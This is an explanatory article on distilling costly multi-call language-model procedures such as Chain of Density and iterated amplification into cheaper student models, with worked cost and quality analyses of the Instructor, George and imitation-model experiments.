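# Distilling a costly multi-call procedure into a cheaper model

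## Multi-call procedures, distillation and amplification

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher. In its oldest form, the teacher is a large neural network, or a group of them, and the student is a small one. Researchers have since also distilled procedures that call a language model several times on one input before returning an answer. The model may draft an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, or answer the same question ten times and take a vote. Such multi-call procedures often give better answers than a single call, but they are slow and expensive. One remedy is to run the procedure on a set of inputs, store each input with its final output, and train a cheaper model to produce the output directly from the input.

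A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It generates text by repeatedly picking a token and appending it to the text. A call is one run of this process, from prompt to finished output.

### A small procedure and its cost

For example, a model can summarise a news article over several calls. The first call provides the article and asks for an eighty-word summary. The second provides the article and the summary, and asks for a list of important facts that the summary lacks. The third provides the article, the summary and the list, and asks for a new summary that includes the missing facts without being longer. The second and third steps then repeat with the new summary. Each round after the first draft takes two calls, so *n* rounds take 1 + 2*n* calls in total, or seven for three rounds.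 In the three-round case, the user sees only the last summary, and the first draft, the three lists and the first two rewrites are intermediate steps.

The count of seven calls, if anything, understates the computation required, because every call processes the article again and the later ones also process drafts and lists. The calls must also run one after another, so extra hardware does little to shorten the wait. Snell (2026), in the Berkeley thesis *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, adds that test-time computation treats each prompt independently and so repeats work across related questions.

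*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) discusses Rephrase and Respond, in which the model restates the question at greater length in one call and answers the restated version in a second. Another procedure, Branch-Solve-Merge, has the model draw up a plan, handles the plan's branches in separate calls and merges the results. Chain-of-thought prompting needs only one call, but it also has intermediate steps because the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

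### The set-up and the loss

Write *S* for the procedure, *p* for the model it calls and *x* for the input. A run of the procedure gives

*S*(*x*; *p*) → *z*, *y*

where *z* stands for all the intermediate steps and *y* for the final output. This follows the notation of Yu and colleagues, who keep *y* and throw *z* away. Running *S* on inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ leaves a set of recorded pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ). The experimenter then fine-tunes a student *q*, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, so as to minimise

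*L*(*q*) = − Σᵢ log *q*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ).

Here *q*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student, given *x* and nothing else, would write exactly *y*. It is a product of the probabilities of the separate tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

−log *q*(*y* | *x*) = − Σⱼ log *q*(*y*ⱼ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁).

A recorded token adds nothing to the loss if the student assigns it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. The student therefore lowers the loss by assigning higher probability to each token in the teacher's output, given the input and the preceding tokens.

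The loss rewards the student for matching the teacher's summary, including any errors in it. Ba and Caruana (2014) likewise note in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* that a perfect mimic repeats its model's mistakes. Some experimenters therefore discard a training pair when repeated runs of the teacher disagree. If the student writes a good summary in different words, the loss gives it credit only where the wording overlaps with the teacher's.

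The procedure is random, so two runs on the same article will probably produce different drafts and different summaries. The probability that it returns *y* given *x*, written *P*(*y* | *x*), is the joint probability of *z* and *y* given *x*, summed over every possible *z*. With enough recorded pairs, the loss is lowest when *q*(*y* | *x*) equals *P*(*y* | *x*). So the target is the procedure's input–output behaviour, whichever drafts it went through.

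The formula does not settle whether a model can get from *x* to *y* without writing *z*. As Yu and colleagues note, a model that answers directly still computes intermediate results, but it holds them as vectors in its layers instead of writing them out. The student must therefore do whatever the drafts and lists accomplished within its layers. It can spread that work over a hundred or so tokens when it writes an eighty-word summary, but over only a few when it outputs a bare number.

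### Two savings

The student can be cheaper than the procedure because it makes fewer calls per answer, or because each call goes to a cheaper model. If a call to a large model costs one cent and a call to a small one costs a tenth of a cent, the seven-call summary costs seven cents on the large model. Fine-tuning the large model to produce the summary in one call lowers the price to one cent, and fine-tuning the small model to do so lowers it to a tenth of a cent, a seventieth of the original.

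An experiment may use a smaller model, fewer calls, or both, and this choice affects how to interpret a failure. If a small model does worse than a seven-call procedure run on a large one, the cause may be the model's size or the lack of written steps to build on, and the shortfall alone does not show which. Yu and colleagues use the same model as teacher and student, so only the number of calls and the written steps differ.

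Both savings require an initial outlay. A thousand recorded pairs at seven cents each cost seventy dollars. A student that costs a tenth of a cent per summary recovers that after a little over a thousand summaries, excluding the cost of training. For someone who needs only two hundred summaries, running the original procedure is cheaper. *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) reports that in machine translation, generating the teacher's outputs can account for most of the computing bill of distillation.

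### Where distillation comes from

Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and a colleague published the basic method in 2006 as "model compression". Their teacher was an ensemble, a set of separate models that predict jointly. Ensembles are accurate but slow, because every member must run for each prediction. They resemble a multi-call procedure whose calls run in parallel. According to Ba and Caruana, the experimenters passed unlabelled data through the ensemble, collected its scores, and trained one small network on them. The small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

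A teacher's scores can be better training data than the original labels. On a speech-recognition test, Ba and Caruana trained a network with a single hidden layer of 8,000 units on the original labels, and it got 23.1% of speech sounds wrong. A network of about the same size, trained on the scores of nine deeper networks, got 21.6% wrong. One reason they suggest is that the teacher may filter out errors in the labels. The teacher's own error rate was lower still, at 18.5%, and they attribute the gap to a shortage of unlabelled data.

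Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced the name "distillation" and explained what the scores carry. A classifier gives some probability to the wrong answers too, and those small numbers are informative. A picture of a BMW has a slight chance of passing for a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of passing for a carrot, and a student that sees both figures learns something about how the three things resemble each other. The trouble is that the figures are often too small to affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore flattened them with a temperature *T*. If *aᵢ* is the network's raw score for class *i*, its probability becomes

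exp(*aᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*aⱼ*/*T*).

With made-up scores of 10 for the BMW, 4 for the truck and 0 for the carrot, the probabilities at *T* = 1 are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At *T* = 5 they are 70%, 21% and 9%. The student trains on these softened targets at the same temperature, then runs at *T* = 1 after training.

In a speech system, an ensemble of ten networks classified 61.1% of short stretches of sound correctly, against 58.9% for one network trained in the ordinary way. A single distilled network of the same design reached 60.8%, keeping 1.9 of the 2.2 points that the ensemble had added, or about 86%. That fraction, the student's gain divided by the teacher's gain, is also a convenient measure for distillation from multi-call procedures. A second experiment shows how much information the teacher's soft targets carry. Hinton and colleagues removed every handwritten 3 from the student's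 training images, and after they corrected one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could learn about 3s only from the probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

A student can learn from a language model's probabilities in the same way. At each position in a text, the teacher assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the student can learn to match the entire list. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) did this for machine translation and compared it with a cruder method, in which the teacher translates each sentence and the student trains on the translation as though a person had written it. The cruder method minimises exactly the loss *L* above. It replaces each list of probabilities with a 1 for the token the teacher wrote and a 0 for all the rest. A single pair therefore no longer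 shows which of the other tokens the teacher considered more likely, as it did with the garbage truck and the carrot, and the student can learn this only from patterns across many pairs.

Kim and Rush found that students trained on the teacher's written translations did better than students trained to match its word probabilities in one language pair and about as well in the other. This was true even though the written translation accounted for an average of only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability for German–English and 2.3% for Thai–English. The rest presumably consisted largely of translations that differ little from the chosen one, though the percentages do not show that.

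The same experiment reduced both the size of the model and the amount of search. The teacher had four layers of 1,000 units and used beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps the most probable. The student had two layers of 500 units and chose the most likely word at each step. It ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality.

For a multi-call procedure, written output is close to being the only practical target. Computing the probability of a final summary given the article would require summing over every draft and list that the model might have written along the way. The last call does supply token probabilities, but they hold only for the particular drafts that preceded it. Training on written output also requires only a set of inputs, because the procedure supplies the answers. The survey *KD4MT* (2026) notes the same advantage in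 translation, where training on a teacher's sentences does not require source texts with human translations.

### Amplification and factored cognition

Amplification means getting better answers from a model by using more calls or steps on each question. The term comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. *Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) defines it as turning a weak policy (any rule that maps inputs to outputs) into a stronger one. Amplification typically applies the weak policy many times, and Christiano expects the amplified version to use far more computation.

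His example is a question-answering system that cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person asks it how solubility is measured, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms). The person can then answer that sugar is about six times more soluble. The system had all the necessary facts but could not combine them in a single step. Here a person chooses the sub-questions, whereas in a multi-call procedure a fixed recipe directs the calls, and the model may also split the question itself.

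Ought, a research non-profit, studied how far such splitting can go. Factored cognition is the general idea of breaking a piece of thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks the reader to imagine having fifteen minutes to answer a hard question, with the option of delegating up to a hundred tasks to copies of oneself who work so fast that their answers arrive at once. Ought calls this one-step amplification, and its later primer on factored cognition calls programs that describe how to break a task down "recipes". *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* gives a simple example, in which a language model splits the question of whether Scooby Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch into what kind of animal he is, how big a Great Dane is and how big the pouch is. If one call splits the question, a separate call answers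 each part and a last call combines the answers, the procedure makes five calls.

The number of assistants grows quickly when the copies get assistants of their own. With a hundred each, two levels involve 10,100 assistants, and three levels more than a million. Distillation avoids this growth by training a student to give the answers of a one-level procedure directly, then using that student as the assistants in the next round. Each round then takes a hundred calls per question, however many rounds came before, in addition to the work of recording the answers and training the student. Alternating between running the procedure and distilling it is called iterated amplification. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried it on small algorithmic problems, training on the question–answer pairs and discarding the decomposition.

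The scheme depends on how much of the procedure's improvement the student learns in training. If the student learns most of it, the next round starts from a better model, which the same procedure may improve again. If the student learns only surface features of the answers, such as length and tone, the next round starts about where the last one did, or possibly lower, because the student also copies the procedure's errors. The experiments on distilled procedures bear on whether a student can learn enough of the improvement for another round to build on it.

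## Twenty summaries: a small model trained on GPT-4's repeated rewriting

One of the smallest experiments of this kind used twenty recorded pairs. *Smarter Summaries w/ Finetuning GPT-3.5 and Chain of Density*, a November 2023 blog post by the developers of the Python library Instructor, describes how they trained GPT-3.5 to write in one call the sort of news summary that GPT-4 produced after three rewrites. The trained model's summaries contained about as many names, dates and places per word as GPT-4's, and cost about a sixtieth as much. Newer models have since replaced both, and the prices are out of date. But the developers published enough of their code and costs for a reader to check most of the result, and some parts of it are better supported than others.

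### How Chain of Density works

Adams, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) developed the rewriting method in *From Sparse to Dense* to study how much information readers like in a summary of fixed length. They measured information as the number of entities per token, where entities are roughly named things (people, companies, places), dates and amounts. To get summaries of the same article that differed in density but not in length, they wrote a prompt that has GPT-4 alternate between listing what a summary lacks and rewriting it, much as in the seven-call example earlier. The first summary is about eighty words long and conveys very little, with padding such as "this article discusses". Each rewrite adds one to three missing entities while keeping the length and everything already covered, until there are five summaries.

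Each added entity must be relevant to the main story, specific (five words or fewer), new to the summary and present in the article. Since the length is fixed, GPT-4 can make room only by cutting filler and merging sentences.

In one example, about a crash at the Chinese Grand Prix, the eighty-word first version contains little more than the fact that Jenson Button hit Pastor Maldonado's car and received a penalty. The second adds both drivers' teams and Fernando Alonso, who gained two places. By the fifth, the summary also includes the lap number, the length of the penalty, the points on Button's licence and three more drivers. Rewriting also loses some details. The fourth version mentions damage to Button's front wing and the rear of Maldonado's car, but the fifth mentions only "damage", although the prompt requires GPT-4 to keep every detail.

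Adams and colleagues ran the prompt on 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, with these average results:

| Summary | Tokens | Entities | Entities per token | First-place votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 6.4 | 0.089 | 8.3% |
| 2 | 67 | 8.7 | 0.129 | 30.8% |
| 3 | 67 | 9.9 | 0.148 | 23.0% |
| 4 | 69 | 10.8 | 0.158 | 22.5% |
| 5 | 72 | 12.1 | 0.167 | 15.5% |
| Human-written | 60 | 8.8 | 0.151 | not in the vote |
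| GPT-4, ordinary prompt | 70 | 8.5 | 0.122 | not in the vote |

The voters were four of the paper's authors. For each article, they read the five summaries in random order and picked the best. They agreed only a little, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.112, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

The votes do suggest that a summary can be too sparse or too dense, since the first and last versions got the fewest. Adams and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the summaries, with similar results. Its marks for informativeness rose from 4.34 out of 5 for the first summary to 4.74 for the fourth, while those for coherence fell from 4.96 for the first to 4.61 for the fifth. Voters liked one summary, about a cyberattack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde, less than the version before it. When rewriting it, GPT-4 had squeezed the attack and the director who confirmed it into one awkward phrase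 to make space for viewing figures.

Adams and colleagues inferred that people prefer a density of about 0.15, the density of the third summary, which was the median choice. That is close to the density of human-written summaries and well above that of the summaries GPT-4 writes when simply asked for a short one. The votes are weak evidence for this preference. The most popular choice was the second summary, at 0.129, which is hardly denser than GPT-4's ordinary output, and the average density, weighted by votes, is 0.14. The voters also never saw an ordinary GPT-4 summary or a human-written one, so their votes cannot show that they liked the dense summaries better than either.

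Instructor's developers nonetheless wrote that the method consistently beats summaries by human annotators. Later evidence suggests otherwise, even for much stronger models. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had readers rank human-written summaries against those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Readers ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of the pairings, depending on the model. The human summaries still led in informativeness and faithfulness when the models were told to correct their own drafts.

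### Four calls to GPT-4, one call to GPT-3.5

In the original Chain of Density, GPT-4 writes all five summaries in one reply to a single call. Instructor's developers split the procedure into several calls so that their code could check each summary before requesting the next. In the first call, GPT-4 writes a padded draft. In each of the next three, it receives the article and the previous summary, and returns a denser version and a list of entities that are still missing. Instructor's example code uses gpt-4-0613, a June 2023 version of GPT-4, as the teacher.

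The code rejects a rewrite that has fewer than 60 tokens or fewer than 0.08 entities per token. It also rejects a rewrite if the model's output lists no missing entities or lists any dropped ones. Each rejection leads to another attempt, so the procedure takes at least four calls.

The developers drew 120 articles at random from the collection that Adams and colleagues had published and held back 20 for testing. They made the training summaries under stricter rules than those in the tutorial code. GPT-4 had to redo any rewrite below 0.12 entities per token, up to three times. The developers then took the densest summary in each chain, even if it was not the last, and kept it only if it reached 0.15. Producing 75 summaries this way cost $63.46, or about $0.85 each.

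They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 20, 50 or 76 recorded pairs, with four or five passes through the data (OpenAI's system chose the number). Each student received an article and a short description of the wanted output, a concise summary with as many entities as possible, and wrote one summary. For comparison, the developers gave untuned GPT-3.5 a similar request. On the 20 test articles, they reported:

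| Model | Entities per token | Seconds per summary | Tokens, all 20 | Cost, all 20 | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, untuned | 0.12 | 16.8 | 51,162 | $0.20 | none |
| GPT-3.5, 20 pairs | 0.15 | 2.1 | 56,573 | $0.20 | $0.70 |
| GPT-3.5, 50 pairs | 0.14 | 2.1 | 49,057 | $0.17 | $1.40 |
| GPT-3.5, 76 pairs | 0.14 | 2.1 | 51,583 | $0.17 | $1.80 |
| GPT-4, three rewrites | 0.15 | 49.5 | 409,062 | $12.90 | none |

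The teacher scored 0.03 above the untuned model. On these rounded figures, the student trained on 20 pairs closed the whole gap, and the other two closed two-thirds of it. It seems odd that students trained on more data did worse. The developers suggest that the larger sets needed more passes, or that the students picked up other habits from them, such as a more abstract style. The difference may also be chance, since 0.01 entities per token is less than one entity in an 80-token summary, and the developers gave no measure of how much the scores varied across the 20 articles. It is also unclear whether readers would find 0.14 worse than 0.15, given the votes in Adams and colleagues' test.

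Most of the student's measured speed-up has no clear connection to its training. The student was almost 24 times as fast as the teacher, but it was also eight times as fast as untuned GPT-3.5, which handled nearly the same number of tokens. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights and leaves the amount of computation per token about the same, so the gap between the student and untuned GPT-3.5 probably came from how busy OpenAI's servers were or which machines ran each model. At the untuned model's speed, the student would have been three times as fast as the teacher.

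### What the saving consists of

The cost figures are more informative, because they let us separate the effect of fewer calls from that of a cheaper model. For the same 20 articles, the teacher used 409,062 tokens and the student trained on 20 pairs used 56,573, a factor of 7.2. The teacher cost about $31.50 per million tokens and the student about $3.50, a factor of 8.9. The product of these two factors is the overall cost ratio of 64.

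On those figures, a fine-tuned GPT-4 that wrote each summary in one call, at ordinary GPT-4 prices, would have cost about nine cents per summary, and GPT-3.5 running the whole rewriting procedure about seven cents. The teacher actually cost 64.5 cents per summary and the student one cent.

*The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend* (2026) splits cost the same way, into token count and price per token, for pipelines that write code. One pipeline, with a cheap model for every stage except coding, used 1.32 times as many tokens as another at 0.30 times the price per token, so it cost about 40% as much. The two factors can affect each other, because a cheaper model may write more. A forecast that held the token count fixed was 19% below the actual cost. The seven-cent figure for GPT-3.5 could be too low for the same reason, particularly if a weaker model failed the code's checks more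 often and had to retry.

The student used about 2,800 tokens per summary, mostly to read the article and the instructions. Four calls of that size would use about 11,300 tokens, but the teacher used 20,500. The drafts and longer instructions explain some of the difference, and retries presumably explain much of the rest.

The published savings figures are inconsistent. Instructor's developers claim a fifty-fold saving at the top of the post and about 72-fold in the discussion of costs, while their table lists 64-fold for the student trained on 20 pairs and 76-fold for the other two. The 72 is apparently the average of the three students. Some totals in the table are also wrong. For example, it lists $2.50 as the total of $1.80 for training and $0.17 for use, which add up to $1.97. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion that the student was far cheaper to run.

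### When twenty examples pay for themselves

Let *n* be the number of recorded pairs, *c* the cost of each, *t* the cost of training, *a* the teacher's cost per summary and *b* the student's. The student has then paid for itself after

*N* = (*n* × *c* + *t*) / (*a* − *b*)

summaries. For 20 pairs, the recording cost 20 × $0.85 = $17.00 and the training $0.70. Each summary then saves $0.645 − $0.01 = $0.635, so

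*N* = 17.70 / 0.635 ≈ 28.

With 50 pairs, the student breaks even after 69 summaries, and with 76 pairs, after about 104. The larger sets did not increase density, so the extra pairs only delayed the break-even point. The calculation should also include the $12.90 spent on running the teacher on the test articles, because the student needs to be tested before use. This raises the break-even point for 20 pairs to 48 summaries.

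*Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) applies the same formula to a method that puts the teacher's recorded demonstrations in the student's prompt instead of fine-tuning the student. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, 500 demonstrations cost $29.50 and each task then saved 3.5 cents, so the method broke even after 843 tasks. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday phone and computer apps, 147 demonstrations cost $86.73 and each task saved 42 cents, so it broke even after 207. Instructor's student broke even sooner because it cut the teacher's cost per answer by 98%, compared with 59% on ALFWorld and 71% on AppWorld, and because it was trained on only 20 examples.

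The break-even of 28 summaries assumes that the user would otherwise have paid for the full procedure. Untuned GPT-3.5 cost one cent per summary, the same as the student, so a user content with the untuned model's output would save nothing by spending the $17.70. The money would raise entity density from 0.12 to 0.15 per token, which adds two or three entities to an 80-token summary. That increase is worth paying for only if the denser summaries are better.

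### What the density score leaves out

The developers measured quality only by entity density, which they had also used to choose the training summaries. Training a student on the teacher's best outputs is reasonable, but it makes the comparison harder to interpret, because the student learned from summaries selected for density and was then compared with the teacher's ordinary output. Every training summary had at least 0.15 entities per token, while the teacher's summaries in the test averaged 0.15. So the student trained on 20 pairs matched the teacher's usual density after learning from its densest summaries, and the other two students fell slightly short of the minimum in their own training data.

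Listing names can also raise the score without improving the summary. The code for checking the teacher's rewrites counts every mention of an entity that the software finds, whereas Adams and colleagues counted each entity once. If the developers scored the test with the same code, repeating a name would have raised the score too.

Nobody measured whether the summaries were true to the articles. An invented date counts as much as a real one, and so does a real name attached to the wrong event. The automatic checks during rewriting don't catch these errors because none of them compares the summary with the article. Adams and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate whether the content of their summaries came from the article, and it gave scores between 4.96 and 5.00 out of 5. But GPT-4 was judging its own work, and those summaries came from the longer procedure, not from a student model trained to copy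 it.

More recent work suggests that rewriting may not keep summaries factually accurate. *MAMM-Refine* (2025) reports that when a model rewrote its summaries without a separate critique, their scores on an automated test of factual consistency fell for two of its datasets. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) reports that a model refining its own clinical summaries fixed some surface errors but left much unsupported content in place unless a separate detector pointed out the errors. Chain of Density's list of missing entities is a kind of critique, but it only shows the model what to add. It doesn't prompt the model to remove anything false, so errors can pass into the training summaries.

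### Model size or procedure?

Although the teacher's cost can be split between its larger model and its longer procedure, how much each contributes to quality is unknown, because the developers never ran GPT-4 in a single call or GPT-3.5 through the rewrites.

Adams and colleagues found that GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt wrote summaries with 0.122 entities per token, about the same as untuned GPT-3.5 in Instructor's test. The articles came from the same collection, but the prompts differed. Adams and colleagues asked for a "VERY short" summary and did not mention entities, while Instructor's developers asked for them. Still, GPT-4 does not seem to write denser summaries than GPT-3.5 by default. If so, the extra density in the student's summaries came from the rewriting procedure or from the selection of dense examples.

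To find out which, the developers could have trained the same student on 20 summaries that GPT-4 wrote in a single call. A student that did just as well would show that the rewriting was unnecessary. This control would need two versions, one with unselected summaries and one with only those above 0.15 entities per token. GPT-4's ordinary summaries average 0.122, and some must be denser than average, so the developers might be able to collect 20 above 0.15 by searching through enough of them.

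They could also have put a few of the recorded pairs in the prompt of an untuned GPT-3.5. If that had been enough to produce dense summaries, training would have been unnecessary, although the examples would have made every call more expensive. The method in *Inference-Time Distillation* works this way, and its savings on household and app tasks suggest that this is a serious alternative.

There is also no comparison with the original one-call prompt, which has GPT-4 read the article once instead of four times. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested something similar on procedures in which separate calls play different roles. A single model working through all the roles in one conversation performed as well as the separate calls or slightly better. It also cost much less, largely because it could reuse its stored computations for text it had already read. Instructor's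 developers may therefore have been able to get some of their savings without training, by returning to their original prompt. They would have lost the checks between rewrites, but it is unclear how much those contributed.

### The same idea with several hundred articles

A month before Instructor's post, Charlie George, an engineer at the AI company Elicit, tried the same thing on a larger scale and included one of the missing comparisons. For *Fine-tuning ChatGPT* (George, 2023), he ran Chain of Density with GPT-4 on several hundred news articles, then fine-tuned ChatGPT on the final summaries in a single pass to avoid overfitting. He compared the student with the full procedure and with GPT-4 answering the ordinary prompt from Adams and colleagues' paper in one call.

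GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the student's summary to single-call GPT-4's in 96% of comparisons and rated the student slightly below the full procedure. The student was 63% cheaper than single-call GPT-4 and 11 times as fast. Compared with the full procedure, it was 84% cheaper and 33 times as fast.

Here a smaller model in one call does better than a larger model in one call. The student's advantage cannot come from model size, so George's result is better evidence than Instructor's that the student learned something of the procedure. It is less clear how much it learned, or whether human readers would notice. George does not give the number of test articles. The prompt for single-call GPT-4 asked only for a very short summary, while the student was trained on summaries full of detail, so a judge biased towards detail would favour the student almost every time. A better baseline would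 have been a single GPT-4 call that asked for as many entities as possible.

George relied on an earlier finding that GPT-4 as a judge agrees with people 85% of the time. Agreement may be much lower on Chain of Density summaries. When Adams and colleagues compared GPT-4's overall ratings with their own preferences, the correlation was only 0.31, the highest among the ratings they tried. Model judges also seem poor at noticing invented content. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, six openly available models judged hallucinations in medical summaries, and their agreement with radiologists scored between 0.37 and 0.55. The models missed some hallucinations and reported others that were not there. Liu and colleagues add that a single overall verdict tends to mix up fluency with content, so a summary can win while leaving out important facts.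 A 96% win rate may be consistent with any of these problems.

The two experiments gave quite different savings for what sounds like the same substitution. George's student cost about a sixth as much as the full procedure, and Instructor's a sixty-fourth. By George's percentages, the procedure cost only 2.3 times as much as one ordinary GPT-4 call, which would make sense if he had kept the original prompt with all the summaries in one reply. For a single summary, GPT-4 cost 2.7 times as much as his student, whereas by Instructor's figures GPT-4's price per token was almost nine times the student's. A change in OpenAI's prices between the two posts might explain this. The size of the saving depended heavily on how inefficient the teacher procedure was and on what the provider charged at the time.

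### Few examples with newer models

The results on Instructor's page come from 2023 models, although the code there now names gpt-5.4-mini and gpt-5-nano. An archived copy of the post has the same tables of results, but its code names gpt-3.5-turbo in their place. In the current code, gpt-5.4-mini writes the drafts and is also the model to be fine-tuned, so teacher and student are the same model, as in Yu and colleagues' experiments. The page has no results for that setup.

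Later work better supports the claim that a handful of summaries is enough. *Fine-tuning for Better Few Shot Prompting* (2025) quotes OpenAI's advice that improvements typically appear with 50 to 100 examples. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026) got most of the benefit from ten. They fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on a larger model's summaries of Canadian court opinions, and tested them on 1,049 opinions in which experts had marked the important arguments. Each summary's score is roughly the share of the facts in those arguments that it covers correctly.

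A student with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.522 before training. In two runs with different sets of summaries, it scored 0.683 and 0.652 after training on ten summaries, and 0.734 and 0.749 after training on a hundred. With a thousand, it scored slightly lower, at 0.717. A student with 4 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Ten examples gave between 57% and 83% of the improvement that a hundred did, presumably because the models could already summarise and only needed to learn which kind of summary to write. The small decline with more data resembles the one in Instructor's table, but can be taken a little more seriously here because the test is larger.

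The teacher in this study wrote each summary in a single call, after some reasoning, so the study is evidence about how many examples a student needs, but it does not show whether a student could learn a rewriting procedure from as few. Elaraby and colleagues ran two comparisons that the 2023 experiments lacked. They prompted the untrained students to list a case's arguments before summarising it, which raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score to 0.624, well short of the 0.717 from training on a thousand summaries. They also trained students on the teacher's reasoning along with its summaries, but this added at most about 0.01 to the score, so for this task the summaries alone worked nearly as well.

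Their largest student, with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.781 after training on summaries from a teacher that scored 0.738. This result also counts against George's premise that a student trained on a stronger model's plain outputs can at best equal that model, from which he concluded that the outputs need improving first. A student trained on GPT-4's single-call summaries might therefore also have beaten single-call GPT-4, though a 96% win rate would be a lot to achieve that way.

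The effect of training on factual errors depended on the student's size. In the smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, the share of important facts missing from the summaries fell from 56% to 31%, but the share that the summaries got wrong rose from 10.2% to 12.2%, or to 14.4% with GPT-5-mini as the teacher. In the student with 8 billion parameters, both kinds of error fell. The smallest student's increase is less bad than it looks, because the student attempted more facts after training. If both percentages are shares of all the facts, it got 23% of the facts it mentioned wrong before training and 18% afterwards, or about 23% with GPT-5-mini as the teacher. Still, its summaries contained more false statements after training, and a measure such as entity density would reflect only the improvement.

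A distilled summariser may need further training for commercial use. *Leveraging Generative Models for Real-Time Query-Driven Text Summarization in Large-Scale Web Search* (2025) describes a small model for a search engine, trained on a large model's summaries of web pages. It learned to summarise, but its summaries were often shallow or only loosely related to the search. The developers attributed this to training summaries that matched their inputs poorly, and trained the model again on examples that people had chosen and labelled.

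## What a small set of recorded answers can and cannot teach

Training on twenty recorded summaries made GPT-3.5 write denser ones, presumably because it could already summarise. The results are different when the student lacks much of the teacher's knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained small models on up to 150 million tokens of conversations with ChatGPT. The students picked up ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. ChatGPT isn't a multi-call procedure, but the training method is the same.

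### Students that sounded like ChatGPT

Before Gudibande and colleagues began their study, several groups had trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To test such claims, Gudibande and colleagues trained three students: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. The training data included about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. The smallest training set had 300,000 tokens.

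About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. More training data barely changed the ratings, but a larger student improved them. The trends were the same when GPT-4 judged the answers, though it favoured ChatGPT a little more.

The researchers then tested the students on four standard benchmarks: exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), factual questions about Wikipedia topics (Natural Questions), short programming tasks (HumanEval) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Training on ChatGPT's answers produced little or no improvement on any of them, and some scores fell. Adding more data did not help, but larger students did better.

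The crowd workers had apparently responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untrained LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, and the student with the most training did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 99% after 20 million tokens and then stayed level. In one example, a student explained how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, using an overview, a numbered list and a closing summary much like ChatGPT's, but the researchers judged the explanation completely inaccurate. They had also left programming prompts out of the crowd test because the workers could not reliably judge them, so the ratings did not cover one of the students' weaknesses.

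### Imitating one narrow task

Gudibande and colleagues also trained students on a single task at a time. For factual questions, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 examples resembling those in Natural Questions. For summarisation, they recorded ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 online posts and tested the students on news articles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions and a score for the summaries' word overlap with a reference summary.

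| Student | Training data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | broad conversations | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | the task itself | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA 13B | broad conversations | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | the task itself | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | not a student | 31 | 39.9 |

Training on the 6,000 examples closed 64% of the gap between the larger student and ChatGPT on factual questions, while training on the much larger set of conversations widened it. The researchers conclude that copying one specific behaviour is far more feasible than copying ChatGPT as a whole.

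It is less clear what the 6,000 examples taught, but the student probably learned to give short answers from what it already knew. The examples can cover only a tiny part of Wikipedia, so unless they happened to overlap heavily with the test, they probably taught it few of the facts it needed. The test counts only exact matches, so a correct answer inside a chatty paragraph scores nothing. This scoring rule may also explain part of the drop after training on conversations.

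The summarisation results fit this explanation. The article supplies the facts a summary needs, and the smaller student gained nearly as much from general conversations (6.6 points) as from 200,000 recorded summaries (7.1). But the larger student clearly benefited from the task-specific data, so it needed more than general practice in following instructions.

### Selecting an ability or teaching one

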